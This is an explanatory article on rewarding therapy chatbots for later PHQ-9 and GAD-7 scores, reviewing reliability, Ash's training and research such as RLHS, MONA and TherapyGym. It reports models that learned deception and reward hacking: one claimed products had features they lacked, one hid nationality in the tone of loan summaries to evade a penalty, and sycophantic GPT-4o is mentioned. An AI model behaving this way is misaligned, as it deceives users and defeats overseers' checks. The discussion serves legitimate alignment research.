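# Rewarding AI therapy chatbots for later PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores

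## Symptom questionnaires, therapy chatbots and training by reward

A therapy chatbot is a program that talks with people, by text or voice, to help them with distress such as depression or anxiety. The newer ones run on large language models, which developers can train to hold conversations that users like or to improve users' symptoms some weeks later. Clinics already measure these symptoms with two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety.

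Suppose a user, Ruth, scores 16 on the PHQ-9 on the day she installs a chatbot. She talks to it several evenings a week for six weeks, then fills in the same form again and scores 10. Her symptom change is her first score minus her later score, which is 6, and it is positive because she has improved. The proposal is to use that 6 as the reward in training, so that the model does more of what it did with users who improved, like Ruth, and less of what it did with users whose scores stayed the same or rose.

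### The two questionnaires

The PHQ-9 asks how often nine problems have bothered a person over the last two weeks. "Not at all" counts 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. Ruth's two forms might look like this:

| Problem | First form | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure in doing things | 2 | 1 |
| Feeling down, depressed or hopeless | 2 | 1 |
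| Sleeping badly or too much | 3 | 2 |
| Feeling tired | 3 | 2 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 1 | 1 |
| Feeling bad about herself | 3 | 2 |
| Trouble concentrating | 2 | 1 |
| Being slowed down or restless | 0 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

Six problems eased by one step each. Nothing on the form asks why.

The GAD-7 uses the same four answers and two-week period as the PHQ-9 but covers seven problems: nervousness, being unable to stop worrying, worrying too much about different things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability, and fear that something awful might happen. Total scores range from 0 to 21. In *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) picked these seven from thirteen candidate questions because they correlated most strongly with the total score on all thirteen.

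Because the forms ask only about the past two weeks, a reward based on their scores can miss what happened earlier. Ruth's second form covers weeks five and six, so it would not record a terrible third week from which she had recovered. Spitzer and colleagues suggested that treatment trials might do better to ask about a shorter period, such as the past week.

Clinicians group the totals into severity bands. On the PHQ-9, 0 to 4 is minimal, 5 to 9 mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe and 20 or more severe, according to *Patient-Provider Matching, Engagement, and Outcomes of a Digital Mental Health Treatment Platform*, a cohort study of an online service. Ruth has moved from moderately severe to moderate. The GAD-7 scoring instructions, *GAD-7 Anxiety Severity* (2017), set the thresholds for mild, moderate and severe anxiety at 5, 10 and 15. A high total is not a diagnosis.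 When mental health professionals interviewed 965 of the patients in the GAD-7 study, they found that 89% of those with generalised anxiety disorder had scored 10 or more, but only 29% of the patients with scores that high had the disorder.

How far we can trust a difference between two completed questionnaires depends partly on test-retest reliability, the agreement between answers that the same people give a short time apart, when their condition has presumably not changed. Perfect agreement would be 1. *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service*, a case study from the English health service, gives the usual figure for the PHQ-9, 0.84. It comes from patients who filled in the form at a clinic and answered the same questions by telephone within 48 hours. Spitzer and colleagues found 0.83 for the GAD-7 among 236 patients who answered the questions twice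 within about a week. These are good values for such short forms, but a reliability of 0.84 still means that about 16% of the variation in scores is due to chance, such as a bad night before the form or a different reading of "several days".

Converting that percentage into points requires knowing how widely scores typically vary. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, followed 305 adult users of Ash, a chatbot from the New York company Slingshot AI. Everyone scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 at the start. Their first PHQ-9 scores averaged 15.5 with a standard deviation of 4.94, so roughly two thirds of such users score between 10 and 21. Their first GAD-7 scores averaged 13.1 with a standard deviation of 4.42.

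The standard error of measurement, the typical error in one score, is the standard deviation times the square root of one minus the reliability. For these users' PHQ-9 scores that is 4.94 × √0.16, or about 2 points. Ruth's symptom change combines the errors of two forms, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 2.8 points. If her condition had not changed, chance alone would move her score by more than 5.5 points (1.96 × 2.8) only about one time in twenty. This calculation is rough because the reliability comes from a different group of patients, but the result is close to the thresholds that services use. NHS Talking Therapies, the English programme in the case study above, counts a PHQ-9 fall of 6 or more points as reliable improvement. For the GAD-7, the same arithmetic gives about 5 points, which is also the criterion in *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact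 Therapy Service*, a comparison of ways to count a patient as a success.

The threshold researchers cite most often for a meaningful change on the PHQ-9 is slightly lower, at 5 points. It comes from *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* (Löwe, Unützer and colleagues, 2004), which studied 434 patients, with an average age of 71, in a trial of treatment for late-life depression. Some of them completed the questionnaire twice, seven days apart, and the team set the "minimal clinically important difference" at two standard errors of measurement. Despite its name, the 5-point threshold is therefore based on the questionnaire's measurement error, not on asking patients what mattered to them. *Digital mental health interventions as stand-alone vs. augmented treatment as usual* pairs it with a 4-point threshold for the GAD-7.

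Later researchers did ask patients how much they had changed. In *How much change is enough?* (2022), Kounali, Button and colleagues interviewed 400 people in UK primary care four times, two weeks apart, and compared their questionnaire scores with their own ratings of change. In *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (2021), Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues used two trials with 1,122 patients and defined a meaningful change as the one at which a patient with a given first score has a 50% chance of reporting that they feel better. The threshold can therefore vary with the first score, which seems right because 5 points are less than a third of Ruth's 16 but more than half of a first score of 9.

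Ruth's 6-point change meets both the 5-point and the 6-point rule. If her GAD-7 score fell from 13 to 9, the 4-point drop would count as meaningful under one rule and unreliable under the other. A developer could avoid choosing between rules by using the raw difference as the reward, and would probably want to, because some users cannot reach a threshold. For example, someone who starts at 5 on the PHQ-9 cannot drop 6 points. Either form of reward would still be noisy, and an error of 2.8 points is large compared with a symptom change of 6.

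The errors largely cancel out over many patients, so the PHQ-9 works well for groups. In the trial that produced the 5-point rule, changes in score distinguished between patients whom independent interviews had classified as still depressed, in partial remission or in full remission. The GAD-7 adds less information than one might expect from a second questionnaire, because its scores overlap with those of the first. Spitzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on self-harm.

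### How a reward changes a chatbot

In reinforcement learning, a model tries behaviours, and training makes those followed by higher reward more likely. The reward is a number that training is designed to increase. For a chatbot, the behaviour is a message, and the policy is the model's rule for choosing its next message, given the conversation so far.

The policy assigns a probability to each possible reply. Suppose Ruth writes that she has cancelled dinner with a friend again. The policy might assign 60% to a sympathetic reply, 30% to a question about what she was afraid of, and 10% to a suggestion that she text the friend. If the model asks the question and receives a high reward, training slightly raises the probability of asking it, both here and in similar conversations. Over many thousands of conversations, these small changes shape how the chatbot tends to respond.

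People cannot score every reply a model produces in training, so developers often build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict a judgement or an outcome. They might show clinicians two replies to the same message, record which one the clinicians prefer, and train the reward model to give the preferred reply the higher score. The reward model can then score replies that no clinician has seen.

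Myopic training rewards each message based on an immediate assessment, never on what happens later. The assessor may consider long-term effects. For example, a clinician may prefer the question about Ruth's fear because they expect it to help her in a month's time. The training is still myopic, because nothing that happens to Ruth during that month changes the reward.

Training on later outcomes, by contrast, gives no reward until Ruth fills in her second form, and then a single number has to serve for every message. In the study of Ash, users' sessions came to 633 messages on average. Working out which of those messages should be rewarded is called the credit assignment problem. The advantage is that the policy can learn to send a message that Ruth dislikes tonight, if messages of that kind tend to come before lower scores.

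### What developers reward now

Ash is a useful example because more is public about its training than about that of most commercial products. *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, Slingshot AI's press release for the July 2025 launch, lists three phases. The model first learns from a large collection of behavioural health data. The company's clinical team then fine-tunes it, teaching it, for instance, when to challenge someone and when to end a conversation. Finally, the model goes through reinforcement learning on "signals from the conversation", both "immediate and longer-term". The release does not define the longer-term signals. The founders, Neil Parikh and Daniel Cahn, gave slightly more detail on Product Hunt's *Ash* page, where they wrote that, through reinforcement learning, Ash notices when users open up, have insights and follow through on goals.

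*Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, a customer story by Nebius, which rents Slingshot its computing power, describes a reward that combines three components into one number. The most heavily weighted is a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. The second is a "value model" that condenses signals from real users, including session ratings, returns to the app and cues in their language. The third is a set of comparative scores from another language model acting as a judge. Nebius gives no exact weights, and as a supplier promoting a customer it has no reason to be critical, but its account is consistent with Slingshot's vaguer one. Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* also reports that Slingshot uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, based on user interactions.

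Most of this reward is myopic, but Ash's training seems to extend beyond the end of a session because part of the reward depends on whether users return to the app. That part rewards engagement, which doesn't always accompany recovery. Hull and colleagues found that 22.3% of the users who stopped holding sessions before week six had improved before they stopped, and a reward for returning would count those users as failures.

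The training method also suits immediate rewards. Rosenberg, a partner at one of Slingshot's investors, writes in the post *Building the Foundation Model for Mental Health* that Slingshot uses Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes several replies at the same point in a conversation, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A reward model can score any number of alternative replies, but Ruth has only one later score, which follows the conversations she actually had.

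Slingshot has questionnaire data from its study with New York University, in which participants filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at the start and again after two, four, six and ten weeks. Average scores on both fell. The paper presents the scores as study results, and no public account of Ash's reward mentions them, though the phrase "longer-term signals" could include them. Slingshot may also have a regulatory reason to be cautious about training on these scores. In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, it describes Ash as a consumer wellbeing app that "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders", which would be harder to defend if the company trained Ash to lower depression scores.

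Academic systems are even further from real patients' outcomes. *TherapyGym* (2026) has a chatbot practise on simulated patients with varying symptoms. Language models then grade the chatbot for safety and on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which measures a therapist's skill in cognitive behavioural therapy, and those grades are the reward. Because the language models' grades may be biased or unreliable, the project also includes expert therapists' ratings to check them against. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) rewards a model for fluent text and for correctly identifying the user's emotion. *Learning When to Ask* (2025) is closer to the questionnaires because its humanoid agent works with the PHQ-8 questions, but the agent learns in simulation and its task is diagnosis, not therapy.

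A search of the research literature up to late 2026 found no therapy chatbot trained on real patients' later PHQ-9 or GAD-7 scores, though a company could be doing this without publishing it. For now, arguments for or against the idea have to rely on what researchers know about the scores, therapy and reinforcement learning in other settings.

There are three possible views on how developers should use the scores. The most direct is that they should reward symptom change itself, because users like Ruth came for lasting relief. A more cautious view is that experts should judge the conversation, and that the questionnaires should stay out of training so that they can be used to test the result. A middle view is that the reward should be a prediction of the later score, which a reward model can supply within days or even minutes of a conversation.

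## The view that chatbots should be rewarded for later improvement

The fullest arguments for rewarding later improvement come from researchers who study general-purpose chatbots, which many people already consult about personal problems. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Days or weeks after a conversation, the company would ask users who had opted in how things had gone. At first it would use the answers only to evaluate the model, then to train it once researchers had validated the measures.

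Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google make a similar case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026). Alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as people intend, and they call it myopic when it relies on what users prefer in the moment and neglects what happens to them afterwards. Their criticism applies to user ratings and also to Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles, because that method also tends to assess one reply at a time.

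Neither group proposes the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 as a reward. Anderson and colleagues use "well-being" in a broad, non-clinical sense. For studies, they suggest the PERMA Profiler, a short questionnaire on several aspects of flourishing, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with questions about the decision or habit the user wanted help with. They also mention regret, clarity and progress towards goals. Denton and colleagues name no questionnaire, but they list thinking skills, relationships, emotional well-being, and a person's sense of identity and agency as areas where long-term effects matter. A developer who rewarded symptom change would be applying their reasoning to a much narrower measure.

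### The argument

The argument starts from the fact that useful help can be unpleasant. Anderson and colleagues point out that a good mentor doesn't praise every idea and a trained therapist doesn't accept every story a client brings. We trust them partly because they tell us things we would rather not hear. After Ruth's cancelled dinner, for instance, being asked what she was afraid of is less pleasant for her than sympathy but may do her more good.

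Suppose users rate a conversation 4.6 out of 5 on average when the chatbot offers sympathy and 3.9 when it asks the question. Training on those ratings would make the chatbot ask the question less often, regardless of how it affects users over the following month. Anderson and colleagues add that business incentives push in the same direction, because a company that charges by use or sets retention targets benefits when conversations continue, even when the user would be better off with fewer of them.

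A later measure could reverse the ranking. In a hypothetical case, PHQ-9 scores fall by an average of 5 points among users who mostly receive sympathy and 6 points among those whom the chatbot often questions. A reward based on symptom change would then favour questioning, and nobody would need to know beforehand which approach worked. The conclusion holds only if the two groups were alike to begin with and the developer has enough users to detect a one-point difference.

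Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. There is nothing wrong with the chatbot answering once, "They're probably just busy...don't overthink it," but a user who hears this for weeks may put off looking honestly at the situation. If she asks twenty times and is pleased each time because the reply is kind and plausible, the developer's data will contain twenty successes. Ratings of single replies can't measure the harm, because it comes from the repetition.

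They describe three kinds of training signal that could help, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites her to consider the other person's perspective, and offers support without endorsing her interpretation. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The second is a value model, which predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out. The third compares whole histories, preferring those that end in clarity or less regret to those that end in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". With this method, the developer doesn't have to decide which of the twenty replies did the damage, but does have to wait for the outcomes and collect them.

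Rewarding symptom change most resembles the comparison of whole histories, yet the PHQ-9 could favour the wrong user in this example. A user who accepts in week five that the other person isn't interested may sleep badly and feel low in week six, and so score worse on a form about the last two weeks than a user who is still hoping. Questions about regret or clarity would probably favour the user who has accepted it. The example therefore supports measuring later more strongly than it supports measuring symptoms.

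Anderson and colleagues want separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness, well-judged uncertainty and the user's agency, rather than any single number. They also want explicit limits on unjustified agreement, encouragement to escalate, and manipulation. A developer who rewarded a chatbot only for lowering PHQ-9 scores would be going further than they recommend.

### Evidence that immediate approval misleads

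In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. Anderson and colleagues take this as evidence that training narrowly for short-term approval can undermine users' trust. They also cite experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which users became more dependent on models that readily agreed with them. Denton and colleagues, summarizing the same work, report that these users also saw themselves as less responsible for their conflicts and were less willing to repair the relationship.

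A larger experiment tested whether people benefit from the advice they accept. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned each of a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These versions differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether those instructions asked for specific advice, and whether the model had personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control, people talked about their hobbies.

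Participants filled in questionnaires before the conversation, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the final round. The team combined ten measures, including the PHQ-2 and GAD-2 (short versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7), into one well-being score.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Their well-being was no better than the hobby group's. It was slightly lower immediately after the conversation, by 0.09 on the combined score, and by the follow-up the difference of 0.02 was indistinguishable from zero. On the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, roughly 6 to 8% of participants in each condition deteriorated, with no clear difference between conditions.

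A developer who took willingness to follow advice as a sign of success would have counted three quarters of these conversations as successes. To that extent, the study supports measuring outcomes later. But talking about problems felt a little worse than talking about hobbies and brought no extra benefit afterwards, so the study doesn't provide an example of discomfort leading to later improvement. It also involved a single conversation with members of the general public, not weeks of use by people with depression.

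People whose chatbot had their personal information scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than people whose chatbot lacked it. This result is more encouraging for outcome-based training because it shows that a later questionnaire can detect a difference between two versions of a chatbot, although the difference was small and the experiment had about two thousand participants.

Some effects may appear only with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk with an AI model for a month and took measures before and after, including depression and anxiety. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a companion study, a single conversation had no such effect. The researchers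 did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the harm does depend on repeated use, a developer who checks on users after one session would miss it.

### Judging advice by its consequences

The best experimental support for the general idea comes from research on consumer advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which raters judge a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulated consequence. They tested it on buying a product, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course.

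In each task the user has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three options. The chatbot has a table of the options' prices and features, which the user has to ask it about. The team scored each decision by its true value to the user. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable option scores up to 1, and the cheapest suitable option scores the full 1.

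During training, another language model played a user who rated the chatbot either right after deciding what to buy or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Trained on immediate ratings, a small model called Llama-2-7B learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of users' decisions fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, its average rating was lower, at 0.41, but the true value rose to 0.18. Immediate ratings also reduced the true value of decisions about restaurants and courses, and hindsight ratings improved it.

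The team then ran a study with 200 people, using a newer model, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, learned whether any item they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the item, and the team counted returns as regret.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
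| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

Liang and colleagues explain the result by saying that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out. The chatbot's words influence that guess, so the chatbot can earn a higher rating by making the user too optimistic. A rater who knows the outcome doesn't have to guess. This works as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, which the team can ensure by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot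 model simulated the outcomes itself, the true value of decisions was still positive, at 0.12.

Simulated consequences are also far more convenient than real ones. A simulator produces an outcome in seconds, while Ruth's second form arrives after six weeks, if at all, and an illness or a new job may have affected her score. A simulator can also show the outcomes of two different replies to the same message, which can't be observed with a real person, and bad advice given in a simulation harms no one.

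But a simulator for therapy would be much harder to build than one for shopping. A shopping simulator can use a table to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but no table contains the score Ruth would have had if the chatbot had asked about her fear. The simulator would have to rely on a language model's predictions about what helps depressed people. Liang and colleagues themselves expect that consequences unfolding over many stages will need more elaborate simulation.

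Real questionnaire scores avoid that problem but lack the independence the method relies on. Ruth fills in her second form after six weeks of talking to the chatbot, which may have influenced how she answers as well as how she feels. The shopping experiment is good evidence for judging advice by its outcome, but weaker evidence for doing so when the user reports the outcome herself.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise between instant ratings and a wait of several weeks. Its system, BITE, asks for a user's judgement around the time of the conversation and again when it detects a later event that may be related. Ruth might get the second question after her next dinner with the friend. Her answer would concern one piece of advice, whereas her PHQ-9 score reflects everything that happened in a fortnight. The paper notes that detecting an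 event doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice or that the advice had any effect.

### What recommender platforms learned

Companies that recommend posts and videos faced the same choice between immediate and later measures years before chatbots did. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), a group from industry and universities, wrote *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* after a workshop that included staff from seven platforms. They report two experiments in which the early result later reversed. When YouTube showed fewer tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years.

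Both cases show that a company can draw the wrong conclusion by measuring too soon. But they concern how much people used the product, not how they felt.

Platforms have had more success with surveys about single items, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used them. Since most users never see a survey, the platforms train models to predict how users would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, but companies still find such predictions useful for ranking.

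Surveys about people's lives as a whole have been much less useful, and one platform concluded from its experience that "a narrow scope works". Even large changes to ranking usually shift measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users of its new ranking system and a group that had gone without it for six months. Instagram found that hiding "like" counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but left general well-being unchanged.

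The PHQ-9 is closer to the broad surveys, because it covers two weeks of a person's life, not one conversation. Among Ash users, 0.05 standard deviations would be a quarter of a point on the PHQ-9. A therapy chatbot should be able to do better than a news feed, because it addresses depression directly and many of its users start with high scores that have room to fall. But a developer has to compare versions of the chatbot, and two reasonably good versions may differ from each other much less than either differs from no help at all.

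The platforms' experience also shows how a company can redefine "long-term" to suit itself. Denton and colleagues note that recommender companies moved away from clicks, but mostly towards retention, which the companies treat as a proxy for lasting satisfaction. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from Meta, which asks users immediately after a video how likely they are to return for more posts like it. Meta's researchers present this as capturing long-term user value, and they test it by checking whether people come back the next day.

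Symptom scores don't have this fault, provided that users who recover and delete the app still fill in the form.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends that platforms act on users' stated preferences, or on predictions based on those preferences. Outside surveys of regret would then be used to check whether the platform is serving its users, rather than to train the system.

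### Objections and replies

Anderson and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal, including that follow-up answers are too noisy to train on because they may be biased, few in number and specific to one kind of problem. They agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already train on engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives in the long run and which nobody audits. Denton and colleagues also acknowledge that diary studies and long-running panels are hard to scale up, and that it is difficult to attribute a change in someone's life to a particular behaviour of a model. They call for new methods of turning such evidence into training objectives, but don't claim to have one.

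Comparing later scores with engagement is fair for general chatbots. It is less persuasive for therapy, where developers can also train on clinicians' judgement, as Slingshot does. Supporters of later scores would have to show that the scores are better than expert ratings, not just better than retention.

Following users for weeks could also threaten their privacy by encouraging companies to collect more and more data about them. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-up should be voluntary, minimal and designed to protect privacy. Yet even a nine-question form contains health information, including an answer about thoughts of death or self-harm, and a developer can train on it only by linking it to transcripts of the person's private conversations. Making follow-up voluntary protects people who refuse, but it also means the chatbot is trained only on those who agree.

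Another objection is that a company doesn't need to change the training, because it could add features such as different modes to an ordinary model. Anderson and colleagues think such features help, but they expect a model trained for approval to keep undermining them.

One objection is that training for long-term well-being is paternalistic, because the company has to decide what well-being is and may then push users towards it. Anderson and colleagues would let the user choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does as she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of her own goals, and she could overrule it or change its role. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings and labels also influence people. Denton and colleagues stress that ideas of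 well-being differ between cultures. They want developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values, and they warn against replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare.

This objection is weaker for therapy chatbots than for general ones, because someone who seeks help with depression has already chosen the goal that the PHQ-9 measures. It still applies when that person also wants something else. Suppose Ruth is thinking of confronting her mother about her childhood, and believes that doing so would be worth several bad weeks. Training a chatbot only to lower her score by week six would give it an incentive to talk her out of the confrontation, and her right to overrule the chatbot would help only if she noticed what it was doing.

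## The view that experts should judge the conversation and questionnaires should only test the result

A supervisor reviews a trainee therapist's session and tells the trainee what to change, often weeks before anyone knows whether the patient will recover. On the cautious view of PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores, chatbots should learn in the same way. Qualified judges, or a reward model that imitates them, would read transcripts and reward the messages they approve of. The developer would then freeze the finished version, randomly assign users to it or the old one, and use the questionnaires to compare symptom change in the two groups. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's advice to recommender platforms on surveys of regret separates training from testing in the same way.

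The main reason for this division is that a measure is better evidence when the chatbot hasn't been trained on it. Suppose PHQ-9 scores fall by an average of 6 points with a new version of the chatbot and 5 with the old one, in a trial large enough to rule out chance. If neither version was ever rewarded for lower scores, the new one probably helps more. If the developer trained the new version to lower PHQ-9 scores, it may have learned to affect how people fill in the form, and the developer would need another measure to find out.

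A trial also uses the questionnaires to compare groups, which they do better than they measure change in one person. But trials are slow and need many users. They also don't fully separate testing from training, because a developer who runs twenty trials and always keeps the version with the lower scores is selecting for low scores, though far more slowly than reinforcement learning would.

### Approval that looks ahead

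Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reward immediate judgements without producing a short-sighted chatbot. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

The problem they want to solve is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. They are most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because each step may look harmless to someone checking it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans by crediting each action with the rewards that follow it. In a conversation of T messages, the credit for message t is

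r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T),

where r is the reward at each step and later rewards may count for less. With MONA, the credit is only

r(t) + a(t),

where a(t) is an overseer's estimate of how much message t improves the prospects for the future. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but the estimate has to come from their own judgement and never from observing what happened next.

For instance, when the model asks Ruth what she was afraid of, a clinician scores the question, and only that score determines whether training makes the question more or less likely. Neither the score for the next reply nor Ruth's questionnaire in week six affects how training treats the question.

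Having clinicians rate every reply isn't enough if training maximises the total of their ratings over a conversation, because the model can then learn to write its third message solely to make its eighth look good. Farquhar and colleagues showed this kind of problem with invented loan applications.

In that experiment, a language model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it based only on that summary. The team wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so they had another language model penalise any mention or hint of it in the summary. They also rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

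With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above 0.4 and received almost no penalties, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. Her summary included praise for her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary instead included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Changing the nationalities throughout the data greatly reduced this model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

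MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the decision no longer affected how the model learned to write summaries. The model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities made no difference.

A therapy chatbot rewarded for later scores could learn a similar two-step strategy, such as spending the week before Ruth fills in the form dwelling on her good days. A clinician might see nothing wrong with any of those messages. With MONA, the clinician's rating of each message would be its only reward, so Ruth's answers on the form couldn't reinforce it.

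This protection depends on approving conversations without considering their outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the approval score measured the quality of that decision. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned to convey nationality through tone. A clinician who saw Ruth's later score before rating her conversations could reintroduce the problem. This is why Farquhar and colleagues are wary of the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues used in their shopping experiments, at least for much more capable future systems.

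However, MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, so if a warm but useless reply fools a clinician, training will reinforce it. Hindsight ratings were designed to address this weakness. MONA also prevents the model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. If clinicians undervalue some way of helping depressed people, a model trained on symptom change might learn it, but one trained with MONA probably wouldn't. MONA doesn't limit the model to replies that clinicians could have written themselves, though, because judging a reply is easier than composing one.

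The team thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended monitoring those systems more closely. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures of an important safety property. Developers of a chatbot that talks to people at risk of suicide seem to fall under that exception.

### Training on a therapist rating scale

*TherapyGym*, which trains a chatbot on simulated patients, puts much of the cautious view into practice. Its reward is based on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which trained raters use to grade a whole session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). They score eleven skills, including setting an agenda, understanding the patient, collaborating, using time well and assigning homework. Each skill is scored from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory.

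The team had a language model play the patients, because training with real patients would have raised problems of consent and risk and repeatedly exposed people to a poor therapist. The team expanded 106 profiles of patients' beliefs, thoughts and behaviour to 13,093. In each session the patient and the chatbot took five turns each, which the team considers equivalent to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. The language model that graded each session also flagged four kinds of safety failure: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or difficulty with daily functioning.

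To check this judge, two licensed CBT practitioners rated 116 sessions between them. Where both rated the same session, their scores correlated at 0.58 on average. The best AI judge's scores correlated with the practitioners' at 0.56, so it was about as consistent with the experts as they were with each other, although neither figure is high. The team dropped two skills from the reward because the practitioners agreed too little about them. One was guided discovery, in which a therapist asks questions that help patients reach their own conclusions, as the question about Ruth's fear is meant to do.

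The reward is the sum of the nine remaining skills, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, minus 0.1 for each type of safety failure. One extra CTRS point on a single skill adds 0.17, which more than offsets the penalty for ignoring a crisis. Even so, removing the penalty raised the average rate of safety failures after training from 0.13 to 0.43, according to the AI judge.

The practitioners then rated 20 sessions from before training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. The average skill score of the chatbot, a small model called Qwen3-4B, rose from 0.9 to 3.4 out of 6 (0.15 to 0.57 on a 0-to-1 scale), or from poor to slightly better than satisfactory. The average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The share of sessions in which the chatbot failed to address a crisis fell from half to a fifth, which is still far too high for a product.

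Part of this gain only brought the chatbot closer to better models. The AI judge gave the trained chatbot 0.59, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.65 with instructions alone. The judge also graded 133 real counselling sessions, giving an average of 0.41 to those that other raters had labelled high quality and 0.13 to those labelled low quality. This is good evidence that the judge can recognise skill outside the simulation. It doesn't show that a chatbot scoring 0.59 is better than a good human counsellor, because the counsellors may not have been practising CBT and were not talking to language models with tidy profiles.

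TherapyGym gives every message in a session the same reward, so an opening message can get credit for what happens eight turns later. This means it isn't strictly myopic, but the reward doesn't depend on anything that happens after the session.

### How well reward models judge counselling

MONA relies on the overseer for all its foresight, so the chatbot will be poor if the overseer judges poorly. In practice, a reward model would do most of the judging. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in this role.

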